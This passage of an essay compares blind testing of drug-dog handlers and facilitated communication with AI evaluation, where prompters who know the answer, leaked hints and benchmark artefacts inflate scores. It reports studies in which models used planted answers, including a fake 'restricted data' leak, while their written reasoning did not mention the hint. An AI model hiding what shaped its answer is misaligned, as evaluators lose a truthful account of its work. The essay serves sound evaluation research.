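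Katharine Beals, of Drexel University's School of Education, objects that recognising letter patterns is very different from understanding words. Nearly all the participants had spent at least two years pointing to letters on boards with the same layout, and could have learned the patterns without knowing what the sentences meant. She adds that the reversed sequences were so unlike English that they would not have helped someone who had learned the patterns by rote. She also points out that the study had no comparison group of people known to be literate.

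Her most useful suggestion is to add a condition in which the letters spell a sentence that nobody reads aloud first. If participants were just as fast without hearing it, they would be following familiar letter patterns. If hearing the sentence made them faster, that would be much better evidence that they could turn speech into spelling, as Jaswal and colleagues believe.

The result also makes the eye-tracking study harder to interpret, because knowledge of spelling makes both explanations of the letterboard messages more plausible. People who know which letters tend to follow one another are better able to write for themselves, but they also need less help from a cue.

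The dispute moved to the journal *Autism Research* in 2026. *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication* (Beals, Hemsley and colleagues, 2026) challenged the accuracy of a commentary by Jaswal and others, who responded with *Independent typers exist*.

Beals also asks why people who can tap out a sentence on a fixed tablet need somebody to hold the letterboard when no letters are flashing. Jaswal Lab says that all the participants in the eye-tracking study were working towards typing without a held board, and that practitioners and nonspeaking people say the assistant helps with attention, emotions and self-control. But an assistant could give that help without knowing the question.

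## Why handlers and facilitators resisted blind tests

By 2017, Lisa Lit called her church experiment "a real career-ender". NPR reported that trainers and handlers had denounced the study and would not cooperate with her on further research. Their refusal also kept handlers from learning whether they needed to stop cueing their dogs or get better at reading them.

Cynthia Otto, who runs a working-dog centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that people felt the handlers had been "duped". They had a point, because the handlers had volunteered and the experimenters misled them about targets that did not exist. Defence lawyers then began citing the results in drug cases. Handlers who agree to have their dogs tested and later learn that they were the subjects themselves have a good reason to refuse next time.

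But this objection applies only to deception, which most blind tests don't need. Lit had to create a false belief because she was studying the effects of false beliefs. A certification test only has to keep the handler from knowing the layout, and when Helfers rolls dice to hide the drugs, nobody has to lie to the handler. Even Lit's experiment could be repeated with a warning to volunteers that some of what they hear that day may be false. The warning might weaken the effect, but the handlers would have agreed to the possibility of being misled.

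Some handlers dislike being told that they might cue their dogs unconsciously, and some don't believe it is possible. They may be sincere and still be giving cues, since Pfungst couldn't feel his own movements either.

### What people stood to lose

Police departments can profit from alerts because civil asset forfeiture lets them keep cash and other property found in a car after a dog alerts to drugs. Andy Falco, a former police dog handler, told NPR that departments care about how many cars they stop and how much money they seize. He thinks cueing starts out subconscious but may become conscious. Falco now works as an expert witness for defence lawyers, so he has an interest of his own.

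The US Supreme Court saw the incentive differently in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug dog. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, argued that police have a strong incentive to train and certify dogs well, because an accurate dog spares officers unnecessary risk and wasted time. Both incentives are real, but their strength varies by setting. A bomb squad risks lives if its dog is unreliable. At a traffic stop, a false alert means a fruitless search for the officer, while a missed one may mean losing an arrest or a seizure, so the pressure is towards more alerts.

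Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Walla Walla, Washington, told NPR that dogs mainly confirm what officers already suspect, and that when the dogs come out, "about 99 percent of the time we get an alert". He meant this as a defence of the dogs. But if the figure is right, an alert adds almost nothing to the officer's suspicion. By Bayes' rule,

P(drugs | alert) = P(alert | drugs) × P(drugs) / P(alert)

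The dog alerts 99% of the time and P(alert | drugs) cannot exceed 1, so the chance of drugs after an alert is at most P(drugs) / 0.99. If officers are right about 60% of the cars they suspect, an alert raises the chance to 60.6% at best. The argument still holds if a lingering smell counts as a find. An Arizona trial judge, whose ruling Ensminger and Papet quote, made much the same point, writing that "it is hard to see why a dog would be necessary" if nearly every car it searched really did contain drugs or their smell.

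Handlers reply that nobody can expect scientific neutrality at a traffic stop, because police are trained to act on suspicion. They are right, and this is a reason to test teams blind beforehand, since nothing at the stop guards against the officer's expectations.

A handler also takes a personal risk, because a defence lawyer can bring up the record of a failed blind test in every later case. A handler who has never taken one has no failure to explain, so avoiding the test makes sense for the individual even if blind tests would improve police dogs as a whole.

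The stakes are more personal for families and facilitators. If a child's typing fails a blind test, the parent may have been talking to the facilitator for years, and the facilitator may have supplied the words of someone she was trying to help. In *Putting FC/S2C/RPM to the Test*, Boynton writes that she understands why facilitators hesitate, because "there is a lot at stake". According to *Interviews with former facilitators*, the facilitators at the O.D. Heck centre were devastated by their results.

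These interests are not evidence about whether a dog or a typing method works, but researchers could test whether money affects alerts. States sometimes change their forfeiture laws. If seizures encourage false alerts, the share of alerts that turn up nothing should fall when departments can no longer keep the proceeds. This test would require records of every alert, which Falco wants handlers to keep, but only some do.

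### A smell left behind

When a dog alerts but a search finds no drugs, the usual explanation is residual odour, the smell that remains after the drugs have gone. Fulmer said this smell soaks into clothing and the lining of a car's roof. Residual odour was also the explanation in *Florida v. Harris*.

In 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Liberty County, Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate. Harris was shaking and refused to allow a search. Wheetley's German shepherd, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the five drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found 200 loose pills of pseudoephedrine, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted again, and this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.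 Wheetley suggested that Harris had left the smell of methamphetamine on the door handle.

The dog may well have smelled traces of the drug, as Harris admitted to making it regularly and being unable to go more than a few days without it. Kagan pointed out that a dog detects an odour, so an alert to a lingering smell is correct even when the drug has gone. But handlers can give the same explanation for every alert where no drugs are found, including those they caused themselves.

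There may be no way to tell whether residual odour caused an alert at a single stop, but researchers could test the general claim. They could leave drugs in some cars for an hour, remove them, and bring in dog teams at various times over the next few days. Other cars in the same row would never have held drugs, and nobody present would know which were which. If residual odour explains the alerts, they should cluster at the cars that had held drugs and become rarer as the smell fades. If the dogs alert just as often at the clean cars, residual odour isn't the reason.

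Police could run a similar check on real cases. When they impound a car after an alert but find no drugs, they could park it among five others and call in a second team that knows nothing about the case. A team that picked one car at random would choose the suspect's one time in six. One result would prove little, but fifty would show whether the first dogs had usually been responding to an odor.

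A comparison car doesn't rule out cueing if the handler knows which car is under suspicion. In a Michigan case that Ensminger and Papet describe, a handler took her dog around the defendant's car and a comparison car, and the dog alerted only at the defendant's. The court thought this reduced the chance of cueing. But according to a defence expert, she knew which car was suspected, so a cue from her could have produced the same result.

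False alerts in certification tests can also undermine the excuse that a dog was responding to residual odour. In the Arizona case, the dog had falsely alerted during certification as well as on the road. The judge accepted that residual odour might account for almost all the false alerts on the road, but asked what could have caused the one in the test, if not cueing or some faulty procedure. The court threw out the dog's evidence.

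### Anxiety in the test room

Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), who defend facilitated communication, argue in *Perspective* that nonspeaking autistic people may fail blind tests because they are very anxious, overwhelmed by noise or light, or thrown by an unfamiliar task. The technique also depends heavily on the relationship with the facilitator, so a test that seems to question that relationship might damage the trust needed for typing.

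Boynton replies that worries about stress seem to have appeared only after the tests had gone badly. The researchers usually chose the most successful pairs, tested them in familiar places with familiar material, and let participants stop at any time. She also argues that people who have supposedly written books and graduated from college through facilitated typing must have coped with more stress than a few simple questions would cause. This argument is weaker, because many people can write a book and still freeze in an exam.

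Researchers can test the anxiety explanation by comparing sessions that differ only in how comfortable they are. Heyworth and colleagues say that studies designed to reduce anxiety have been more likely to support the technique. But studies in natural settings often also let the facilitator know more, which could produce the same improvement. A better experiment would keep the facilitator ignorant of the answer throughout, with some sessions in an unfamiliar office and others at home after weeks of practice. If anxiety is hiding real ability, scores should be higher at home.

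Lost trust is harder to study, because a facilitator who knows that a trial is blind might become tense, and the other person might feel it. Tests that show the two people the same picture in some trials and different pictures in others already control for this, as long as the facilitator doesn't know which kind of trial it is. Any tension would be the same in both kinds, so lost trust can't explain why a pair succeeds only when the pictures match.

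### Presuming competence

The moral objection is that testing whether people can communicate is insulting, because it treats their competence as doubtful. All 13 mothers of nonspeaking autistic children interviewed for *Experiencing social connection* (2020) said that it is easy to underestimate a nonspeaking autistic person. They favoured "presuming competence", the principle that wrongly assuming someone can understand does less harm than wrongly assuming they can't. One mother said of her son that "we have no idea what is there inside of him".

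Heyworth and colleagues argue that many researchers start from the belief that people who don't speak have little to say, then interpret failed tests accordingly. They call this "epistemological violence", the harm researchers do when they present a demeaning interpretation of a group as fact. They point out that language-based intelligence tests have underestimated many nonspeaking autistic people, who did much better on visual puzzles. They also appeal to the right to freedom of expression, and warn that rejecting someone's real words could be a worse violation than the one critics are trying to prevent.

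People have been underestimated, and the danger of silencing someone is real. The argument that presuming competence does less harm works well for the assumption that a person may understand far more than they can show. If that assumption is wrong, a teacher has spent time talking to someone who didn't follow. The argument works badly for the assumption that a particular typed message is the person's own, because a doctor who wrongly assumes this may operate with only the facilitator's consent.

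A message-passing test checks whether the typed answers come from the disabled person. It can do this without assuming that anyone is incompetent, just as a court might check an interpreter's accuracy without insulting the witness. A failure shows that the answers did not come from the disabled person, but it leaves open what that person knows. Boynton argues that one can believe in someone's ability to communicate while rejecting facilitated communication.

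Critics also appeal to rights. *Facilitated Communication* (2018), a position statement by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, argues that the technique is inconsistent with freedom of expression because the messages express the facilitator's thoughts. Heyworth and colleagues cite Article 21 of the UN disability convention, on freedom of expression, in favour of facilitated communication. ISAAC (2014), the position statement of the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, cites the same article against it. Both sides defend the disabled person's freedom of expression, but they disagree about who is producing the messages. That is a factual question, which a blind test can settle but an appeal to rights can't.

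Heyworth and colleagues also offer evidence, counting more than 100 peer-reviewed articles in favour of the technique and about 40 quantitative studies against it. The count means little if most of the favourable studies share the weakness of the observational studies described earlier.

One study they cite used motion sensors on the index fingers of an autistic typist and a facilitator, and found that the typist's finger accelerated towards letters before the facilitator's did. This is better evidence that the typist took an active part, but it doesn't show who knew the word, because a typist can move actively and still follow cues, as in Kezuka's experiments.

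They also point to people who started with a facilitator and now type alone. These people deserve to be heard like anyone else, and ASHA's statement explicitly excludes independent typing. But their ability to type alone now is weak evidence about who wrote their earlier messages, and even weaker evidence about who writes the messages of people who need a facilitator.

Heyworth and colleagues want autistic people to help design further research, and this is compatible with a blind test. Autistic people could choose the room, the pictures, the pace and the rules for stopping, as long as the facilitator doesn't see the answer.

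### Rewarding a dog on time

Dog trainers raise a more practical objection. In *The Double Blind Training Trap* (2026), Weiman, a retired trainer from the Broward Sheriff's Office in Florida, argues that if neither the handler nor the trainer knows where the target is, they can't tell whether an alert was correct, and so can't reward the dog at the right moment. They also can't work out why the dog missed a target. Weiman calls this "shared ignorance".

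He is right that dogs learn from prompt rewards. But his definition of double-blind training is unusually strict, since it bars the handler and trainer from knowing even the purpose of the exercise. The lights in the explosives study show that a handler can search blind and still learn at once whether an alert was right. Handlers can also mix occasional blind searches with ordinary training in which they reward the dog immediately. A dog that has only searched with handlers who know the answer hasn't practiced searching with one who doesn't, as its job requires.

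Weiman objects to one way of training, and he says he isn't against double-blind testing. His article appeared on the website of HITS, the police-dog conference that offered Helfers's class on double-blind certification two months later.

Training records often serve as evidence in court of a dog's reliability. A handler may have good reasons to know where the drugs are during training, but the more the handler knows, the less those sessions prove about what the dog can find without help.

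### What a certificate proves in court

Aldo's records had this problem. Wheetley hid drugs in some vehicles and buildings, left others empty, and checked whether Aldo alerted in the right places. According to the training logs, Aldo always found the drugs and performed "satisfactorily", the higher of two marks. If Wheetley also handled Aldo in those searches, as the opinion seems to imply, he knew where the drugs were. Aldo had also passed a certification test, but with a different handler, and the certificate had expired by the first stop.

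Florida's Supreme Court had ruled in 2011 that training and certification were not enough to show that a dog was reliable. It also required the state to produce records of how often the dog had alerted in the field when no drugs were present, partly because such records might reveal that a handler was cueing the dog. Wheetley, the handler in the case, had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

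The US Supreme Court reversed that decision. To search a car, police need probable cause, which means a fair probability of finding drugs or evidence of a crime. Kagan wrote that courts must weigh all the circumstances and can't insist on a fixed list of documents. She also argued that field records are unreliable because they count alerts to residual odour as mistakes and leave out cars where the dog failed to smell drugs, since nobody searches those. A court can presume that a dog's alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently and successfully completed a training programme, unless the defendant offers evidence to the contrary.

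Her criticism of field records is sound. She prefers controlled tests because the people who design them know where the drugs are. Someone has to know in order to mark the test, but if anyone who knows is in the room, or is the handler, their knowledge can also help the team pass. The ruling does not say who must be kept from knowing.

Harris's lawyers first raised the lack of blind tests at the Supreme Court, which said they should have done so at the original hearing. The court therefore never decided how much weight an unblinded certificate should carry. But it said defendants may argue that a certification programme is too lax or uses faulty methods, or that an officer cued the dog during a particular search. UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* predicted that the ruling would lead to more litigation about drug dogs.

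The ruling therefore gives police little legal reason to adopt harder tests unless defendants challenge the easy ones. To challenge them, a lawyer can now cite the lower pass rates of drug-dog teams when nobody in the room knew the answer.

### Statements by professional bodies

Institutions were quicker to act on facilitated communication. ASHA, which represents speech-language specialists, first issued a statement on it in 1995. The 2018 version is harsher, calling facilitated communication "a discredited technique that should not be used". It says members must warn clients about the technique and could be legally liable if they use it and someone is harmed.

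ISAAC's statement is more restrained. It acknowledges reports that the technique has improved lives and reports that it has harmed them, but says that neither kind can establish who wrote the messages. Based on the controlled studies, it concludes that facilitated communication is not a valid way to communicate, especially about important life decisions. The statement passed by a large majority, though the UK and one other national chapter abstained, according to Communication Matters' *FC and AAC* (2019).

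ASHA mentions as many as 19 other organisations with similar positions. Like the reviews, these statements share some sources and authors, so their agreement shows that the professions accept the evidence but isn't additional evidence.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an organisation run by autistic people, wrote to ASHA in July 2018 while the new statements were in draft. When the final versions came out, ASAN called them "disrespectful and dehumanizing" and objected that ASHA had not developed them together with self-advocates. ASHA had invited comments on the drafts, and disabled people and advocacy groups were among those who responded, but commenting gave them a smaller role than helping to write the statements would have.

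ASAN also complained that ASHA was relying on "incomplete and absent evidence" to presume that none of the messages were the users' own. This complaint is hard to accept for facilitated communication, which had failed so many tests. It is stronger for the Rapid Prompting Method, on which ASHA issued a separate statement, because almost nobody had tested who wrote the messages. But the lack of evidence is also a good reason not to base a medical or legal decision on them. The people who could supply that evidence are mostly those who use the method.

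### An accusation before a test

Betsy Wheaton's family came under suspicion of sexual abuse because of typed messages that her facilitator, Boynton, had unknowingly written herself. Lawyers asked for a blind test only after the messages had made the accusation, though Howard Shane needed little more than some pictures to run it. If someone had run the same test when the typing began, nobody would have had reason to treat the later messages as Wheaton's testimony.

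Shane told The Daily Orange that facilitators were expected to believe abuse had happened, "and then, bam, the accusation happens". The law also requires many facilitators to report suspected abuse, so a false message can quickly reach the authorities. *False Allegations of Abuse*, a page on the critics' website, reports at least 60 such cases by the mid-1990s. It says proponents blamed poorly trained facilitators, but one of the first cases in Australia involved Rosemary Crossley herself and eight facilitators she had trained. Another article there, *What Happens when FC-Generated Allegations of Abuse Get to Court?*, says false accusations continue with the newer letterboard methods.

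The harm extends to disabled people as well as the people accused. A disabled person who really has been abused needs a way to say so that will stand up in court, and untested typing can't provide one. ASHA and ISAAC also warn that facilitated communication takes time away from methods that might let the person communicate independently.

### People who accepted the controls

After Shane's test, Boynton accepted that she had written the accusations and gave up facilitating. She now wants every facilitator to take a blind test. She recommends that an ethics board approve each study, that the results be published whichever way they turn out, and that both facilitator and participant receive support before, during and after the test. The support might address the fear that keeps many facilitators from being tested. The O.D. Heck facilitators also accepted their results and later warned others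 about the technique.

Dog handlers who have tried double-blind tests seem to like them more than the reaction to Lit's study would suggest. After analysing the certification records, Quigley-McBride and colleagues surveyed 20 handlers, whose responses were mostly positive. The handlers found double-blind tests harder, but thought the tests improved their training, made them more confident and were closer to real work. The sample was small, and handlers who dislike such tests may be less likely to take them or to answer a survey about them.

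Other handlers may simply know little about stricter tests, rather than resist them. *Insights from the field*, published in August 2026, reports a survey of bomb-dog handlers that drew 102 responses, 62 of them complete. Of those who answered the question, 69% were unfamiliar with the committee that developed Standard 092, and about a quarter of respondents used no formal training guide. The researchers recruited through social media and dog associations, which probably reached the better-connected handlers, so awareness may be even lower among the rest.

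The same researchers interviewed handlers while they took the Standard 092 tests that no team passed. To guard against their own bias, the researchers had two assistants who knew nothing about the study pick out the main themes independently. Many handlers complained about details such as boxes that slid around, but valued the chance to find their weaknesses. One said they needed to make mistakes "here, not out there". Handlers often lacked time or materials. One was so short of colleagues that they could count on two hands the times they had been able to run their dog. *Insights from the field* warns that teams may resist new certification rules unless someone shows them how to comply.

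## When the person prompting an AI model knows the answer

A researcher gives an AI language model a puzzle she has already solved. Its first answer is wrong, so she types "Are you sure?" The second is wrong too, and she asks the model to check again. The third is right, so she stops and records that the model solved the puzzle.

A person who prompts an AI model and already knows the answer is the closest thing in AI testing to a dog handler who knows where the drugs are. If she objects to wrong answers and accepts the right one, she gives the model a cue, even if she types nothing about the solution. The model could reach the right answer by guessing until she stops asking, much as the horse Clever Hans tapped until his questioner moved.

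### Kambhampati's argument about method

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, described this problem in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM and in a revised version, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). Researchers often prompted a model repeatedly until it produced a workable plan, then credited it with the ability to plan. Kambhampati argued that the model might only be guessing while a person who could tell good plans from bad ones steered it, perhaps without meaning to, in which case the credit would belong to the person.

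He proposed three questions about any result obtained this way. Does a person or a program write the follow-up prompts? Who certifies that the final answer is correct? Do the prompts add knowledge about the problem, or only urge the model to try again?

The third distinction is less clear than it seems. A person who says "Try again" only after wrong answers reveals that the last answer was wrong, while saying it after every answer adds no information.

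The same articles also make claims about models' abilities that later models have made outdated. GPT-4 had solved about 30% of the problems in Blocks World, a standard planning test about stacking blocks, and did far worse when Kambhampati's group changed the names of the objects and actions. He saw no compelling reason to believe that language models could reason or plan. But *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aletheia, a mathematics system built at Google DeepMind, solved an open problem in arithmetic geometry when people gave it only the questions.

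The argument about method applies however able the model is, because a person can steer a strong model as easily as a weak one. Kambhampati also noted that repeated prompting is of doubtful use when the prompter doesn't know the answer, as is usual when someone asks a model a real question. A score obtained by a prompter who knows the answer therefore has the same defect as a drug dog's certificate from a test in which the officials knew where the drugs were hidden.

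### What "think again" is worth

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time. An evaluator with the answer key types "think again" after each wrong answer, up to three times, and stops at the first right one. If the tries are independent, the model fails only when all four are wrong, so the reported score is

1 − 0.6^4 = 1 − 0.1296 ≈ 87%

The first "think again" raises the score from 40% to 64%, the second to 78% and the third to 87%. The model is no better than before. If the evaluator typed "think again" three times regardless of the model's answers, and marked only the fourth answer, the score would go back to 40%.

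Real tries are rarely independent. A model that always solves the same 40% of the questions and never solves the rest would gain nothing from the retries. But on a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that only guesses, without repeating rejected answers, would be right by the fourth try and score 100%.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) compared the two procedures on models of that time. On one reasoning benchmark, GPT-3.5 first got 75.8% of the answers right. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop retrying, the score rose to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, one round of review cut the score to 38.1%, so it must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers. Much of the benefit of using the correct answers came from not having the model review answers that were already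 right. A person who challenges only wrong answers helps the model in the same way, probably without thinking of it as help.

An evaluator can still honestly report an 87% score as the chance that at least one of four tries is right. Whether that score is useful depends on the method used to reject wrong answers. A programmer can run code to see if it works, and a mathematician can use a program to check every step of a proof. Both methods work when nobody knows the answer in advance, so they will still be available when the model is put to real use and there is no answer key.

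### Keeping the answer out of the conversation

The simplest control is to write every prompt, including the follow-ups, before seeing any of the model's answers. The evaluator then can't react to a mistake. But someone who knows the solution can still include a hint in these prompts, for example by mentioning the one theorem that matters. It is safer if the person who writes the prompts has never seen the solution.

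If the test has to be a real conversation, the prompter should not know the answer. Even then, an expert prompter can spot a weak argument or contribute a good idea, so the expert may deserve part of the credit for the result. If the prompter challenges the model's answers, they should challenge right and wrong ones alike. The evaluator can then count how many wrong answers the model corrects and how many right ones it changes to wrong ones.

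Feedback can also come from a program. For planning, Kambhampati preferred an external checker that both sends criticisms to the model and certifies the final plan. The criticisms still count as help, and a checker that identifies the faulty step helps more than one that only reports failure. But every model in the comparison gets the same kind of help, and readers can judge how much help a model had if the evaluator states exactly what the program sends back.

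Finally, the evaluator has to count every attempt, including conversations that someone gave up on.

A test in February 2026 used several of these controls. A group of mathematicians released FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not yet published. Their rules barred AI systems from relying on people for any mathematical idea or for help isolating the core of a problem. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*) pasted the problems word for word into the AI system Aletheia and ran its answers through a checking prompt they had fixed beforehand. They did not ask it to clarify steps they couldn't follow. They emailed the answers to the organisers less than an hour before the official solutions came out.

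They had thought a request for clarification might be within the rules if it contained no mathematics and the full transcript was public, but they also pointed out that only an expert would know which step to ask about. This makes it hard to judge a prompt by its wording. "Could you say more about step 4?" contains no mathematical idea, but if step 4 has the gap, the question shows the model where to look.

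The way attempts were counted also affected the score here. The team ran two versions of Aletheia, which solved four and five problems respectively, as judged by a majority of the experts consulted. The headline figure was six because the team counted a problem as solved if either version had solved it. Feng, Jung and colleagues used their own expertise to name a preferred answer for each problem, and they warned that picking the best of many attempts offers "a potentially huge performance advantage". Here, picking the better of two attempts added one or two problems, which readers can work out because both sets of results are public.

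### Hints written into the prompt

Cues are hard to measure in a conversation, so some researchers deliberately put the answer into the prompt and compare the results with and without it. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 problems from each of four sets, three on mathematics and one, UniADILR, on logic. They avoided multiple-choice questions because a list of options is already a partial hint.

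The hint came straight after the problem. In one version, the user wrote that a professor, a recognised authority, had given the definitive answer. The other version looked like an evaluator's mistake. It contained a line of "restricted data" with the answer and a reminder to a research assistant to delete it before prompting the model. Some hints were correct and others wrong. Some of the professor's hints gave a sum to work out instead of the answer. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

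These are the results for correct answers stated outright, on the logic set and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Problems and model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, professor's answer | Accuracy, "restricted" answer | Hint acknowledged (professor / restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4o | 18% | 48% | 71% | 4% / 3% |
| AIME, Gemini | 68% | 94% | 92% | 0% / 6% |
| UniADILR, GPT-4o | 34% | 54% | 69% | 17% / 1% |
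| UniADILR, Gemini | 41% | 77% | 87% | 35% / 2% |

Gemini's apparent 24-point gain on AIME comes entirely from the accuracy figures excluding responses that broke the required format. Gemini followed the format on 73 of the 100 problems without a hint, but on only 53 when the prompt contained the restricted answer. Out of all 100 problems, it got 50 right without the hint and 49 with it.

GPT-4o kept to the format almost every time, so its gain on the same problems is real. It got 17 right without a hint and 68 with the restricted answer, so the hint produced at least 51 new right answers. Only three responses acknowledged the hint. In at least 48 cases, the model gave a right answer it had not found unaided, and its reasoning didn't mention the hint. Those responses would have looked like ordinary solutions to anyone reading them.

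A low acknowledgement rate is less informative when the model could have solved the problem without the hint, because it may not have used the hint and so had no need to mention it. A high rate can be partly due to the hint's format. When the professor's hint was a sum, Gemini acknowledged it in 76–92% of responses, perhaps because the working had to appear somewhere, while GPT-4o acknowledged it in only 7–39%.

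Giving a model a wrong hint is like showing a facilitator a different picture. On a set of harder school-level arithmetic problems, Gemini's accuracy fell from 68% to 45% when the professor's answer was wrong, and to 30% when the wrong answer was written as a sum with four operations. GPT-4o's accuracy held up against the plain wrong answer but dropped from 68% to 40% with the longer sum. Marioriyad and colleagues measured how often the final answer was correct, not how often it matched the wrong hint. Counting matches would be better evidence of influence, as it was in the Finnish typing tests.

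*Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and compared several kinds of hint. As judged by Claude Sonnet, the models acknowledged 78% of hints about how the answer would be graded, but only 54% of hints based on the user's opinion. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged just 24% of the opinion hints. This makes a prompter's influence harder to detect from the transcript, because a prompter who knows the answer is likely to let slip an opinion.

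But the figure depends heavily on how responses are classified. The study's other method put acknowledgement of users' opinions at 97%, the highest of any kind of hint. The two methods disagree so much that neither number is a reliable estimate of how often models acknowledge following a user's opinion. It is safer to run the same question with no opinion, a correct one and a wrong one, and see whether the answer changes.

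A prompt such as "I think it's 12, but check" may make a model more likely to answer 12, whether or not 12 is right. A mistaken prompter can therefore lead the model to a wrong answer.

### Who supplied the idea

Research done by people and models together also raises the question of authorship, in this case of ideas. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. Those programs establish that the proof is correct, but not which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude.

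In an account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he set Claude and himself on the path of combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right analogous situation. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he names a crucial quantity in the argument that Claude suggested. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses Alpöge's guidance and argues that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done the work alone.

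He may be right, but one joint success can't show what either partner would have managed alone. Somebody would have to give the same model the problem without Alpöge's suggestions or access to the published proof. That experiment gets harder to do over time, because future models may have learned the proof in training.

People also misremember who contributed what, as the Harvard students did when they credited a partner who had contributed nothing. Incentives make this worse. Feng, Trinh and colleagues point out that AI's supporters have obvious reasons to exaggerate its contribution, and that mathematicians have a less obvious one, because a result credited to AI attracts more attention.

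As a remedy, Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short table of who asked for what and who supplied what, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The three human entries on the card for the arithmetic geometry problem are requests to calculate certain constants for three families of mathematical groups in turn. Aletheia returned a fully correct solution each time. The card for a paper on networks shows that Aletheia gave an outline with the crucial ideas, and two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some of them. Both papers would pass a proof checker, but Feng, Trinh and colleagues call the first "essentially autonomous" and the second a collaboration.

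People wrote the final text of both papers. The researchers hold that only humans should be authors, because an author is accountable for everything in a paper, including whether it properly credits earlier work. Readers therefore need the card to see who had the ideas, since the title page lists only the people who take responsibility.

Even an accurate card can give too good an impression, because it covers only the successes. These papers came from a wider effort in which Aletheia made no progress on most problems. In a separate trial on 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it returned 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that experts could mark definitely right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. People also contribute by choosing which problems to try and which answers to pursue,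 and a list of prompts doesn't show those choices.

Saved prompts can also be given to other systems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues did this with a simpler system built on the same underlying model. It failed on all three prompts for the arithmetic geometry paper and on the harder of the two prompts for the networks paper. This is decent evidence that those prompts had not given the solutions away, though a weaker system might have missed a subtle hint.

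Disputes are hard to settle when no such record is public. Feng, Trinh and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged human guidance in its FirstProof solutions but did not disclose what it was. A fiercer argument followed in September 2026, when OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University professor, had been working privately on the problem with Alpöge and several AI models. He contacted OpenAI after hearing that news of their progress had reached the company, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). OpenAI said it had started work two days earlier, prompted by rumours that two famous problems had been solved. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations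 about the proof's origins.

Even a rumour that somebody has solved a problem is useful information, because it suggests that the problem is within reach. A complete set of dated prompts could show whether the AI system received anything more specific, but the Lean version of the proof can't.

### When help belongs in the test

Helping a model during a test can be appropriate. Most people who use a model will correct it, argue with it and give it ideas, and a company deciding whether to buy one for its engineers needs to know what the engineers can do with it. Such a test evaluates the human–AI team, just as a dog and handler can be tested together on a search.

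*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) shows how to measure a person's contribution openly. It compares seven levels of human involvement in a system that carries out research projects, ranging from no human input to human approval of every stage. One setting pauses at three fixed checkpoints and another at six important decisions. Two more allow help only before or only after the experiments, so the comparison can show where human judgement improves the result.

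For such a comparison to be fair, the helpers should know no more than the people who will use the system. An engineer who helps a model find a bug that nobody has located is part of a realistic team. But if she planted the bug herself, she knows which file it is in, and the team's score will be too high even if she says little.

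## Answers left in test questions, files and training data

An AI model can get the answer to a test question even when no person is present to give it away. The question's wording may suggest the answer, the model may be working in a folder that contains the solution, or it may have read the solution during training. These are all forms of leakage, which means any route by which the answer reaches an AI system other than through the ability being tested. Keeping people ignorant of the answer doesn't prevent these forms, so the evaluator has to search the test itself for them.

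### Questions that give themselves away

A test might give a model two sentences, such as "A woman is playing the guitar" and "Nobody is making music", and require it to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Without the first sentence, the model can't work out the right answer, so over many such questions it should do no better than guessing. If it does better, it must be getting the answers from the wording of the second sentences. For example, people who write hundreds of contradictions may often use words like "nobody" and "not".

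A partial-information baseline is the score a system gets when the information needed for the task is missing. It does for a set of questions what a blank search does for a dog team, because any success beyond chance must come from something other than the ability being tested. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a model on language test questions with the needed information removed, and it still beat chance.

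Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, that some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for large language models had the same weakness. For each of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects such as law, moral judgement and spatial reasoning, they trained a simple statistical program to predict the right answer, mostly from how often single words and pairs of neighbouring words appeared in the question. They then scored the program on questions they had held back from training.

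A program like this can't do the reasoning the benchmarks are supposed to test. If it counts only single words, it can't distinguish "the box is left of the ball" from "the ball is left of the box".

The benchmarks had different numbers of possible answers, so Pacchiardi and colleagues used a score that adjusts for guessing, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

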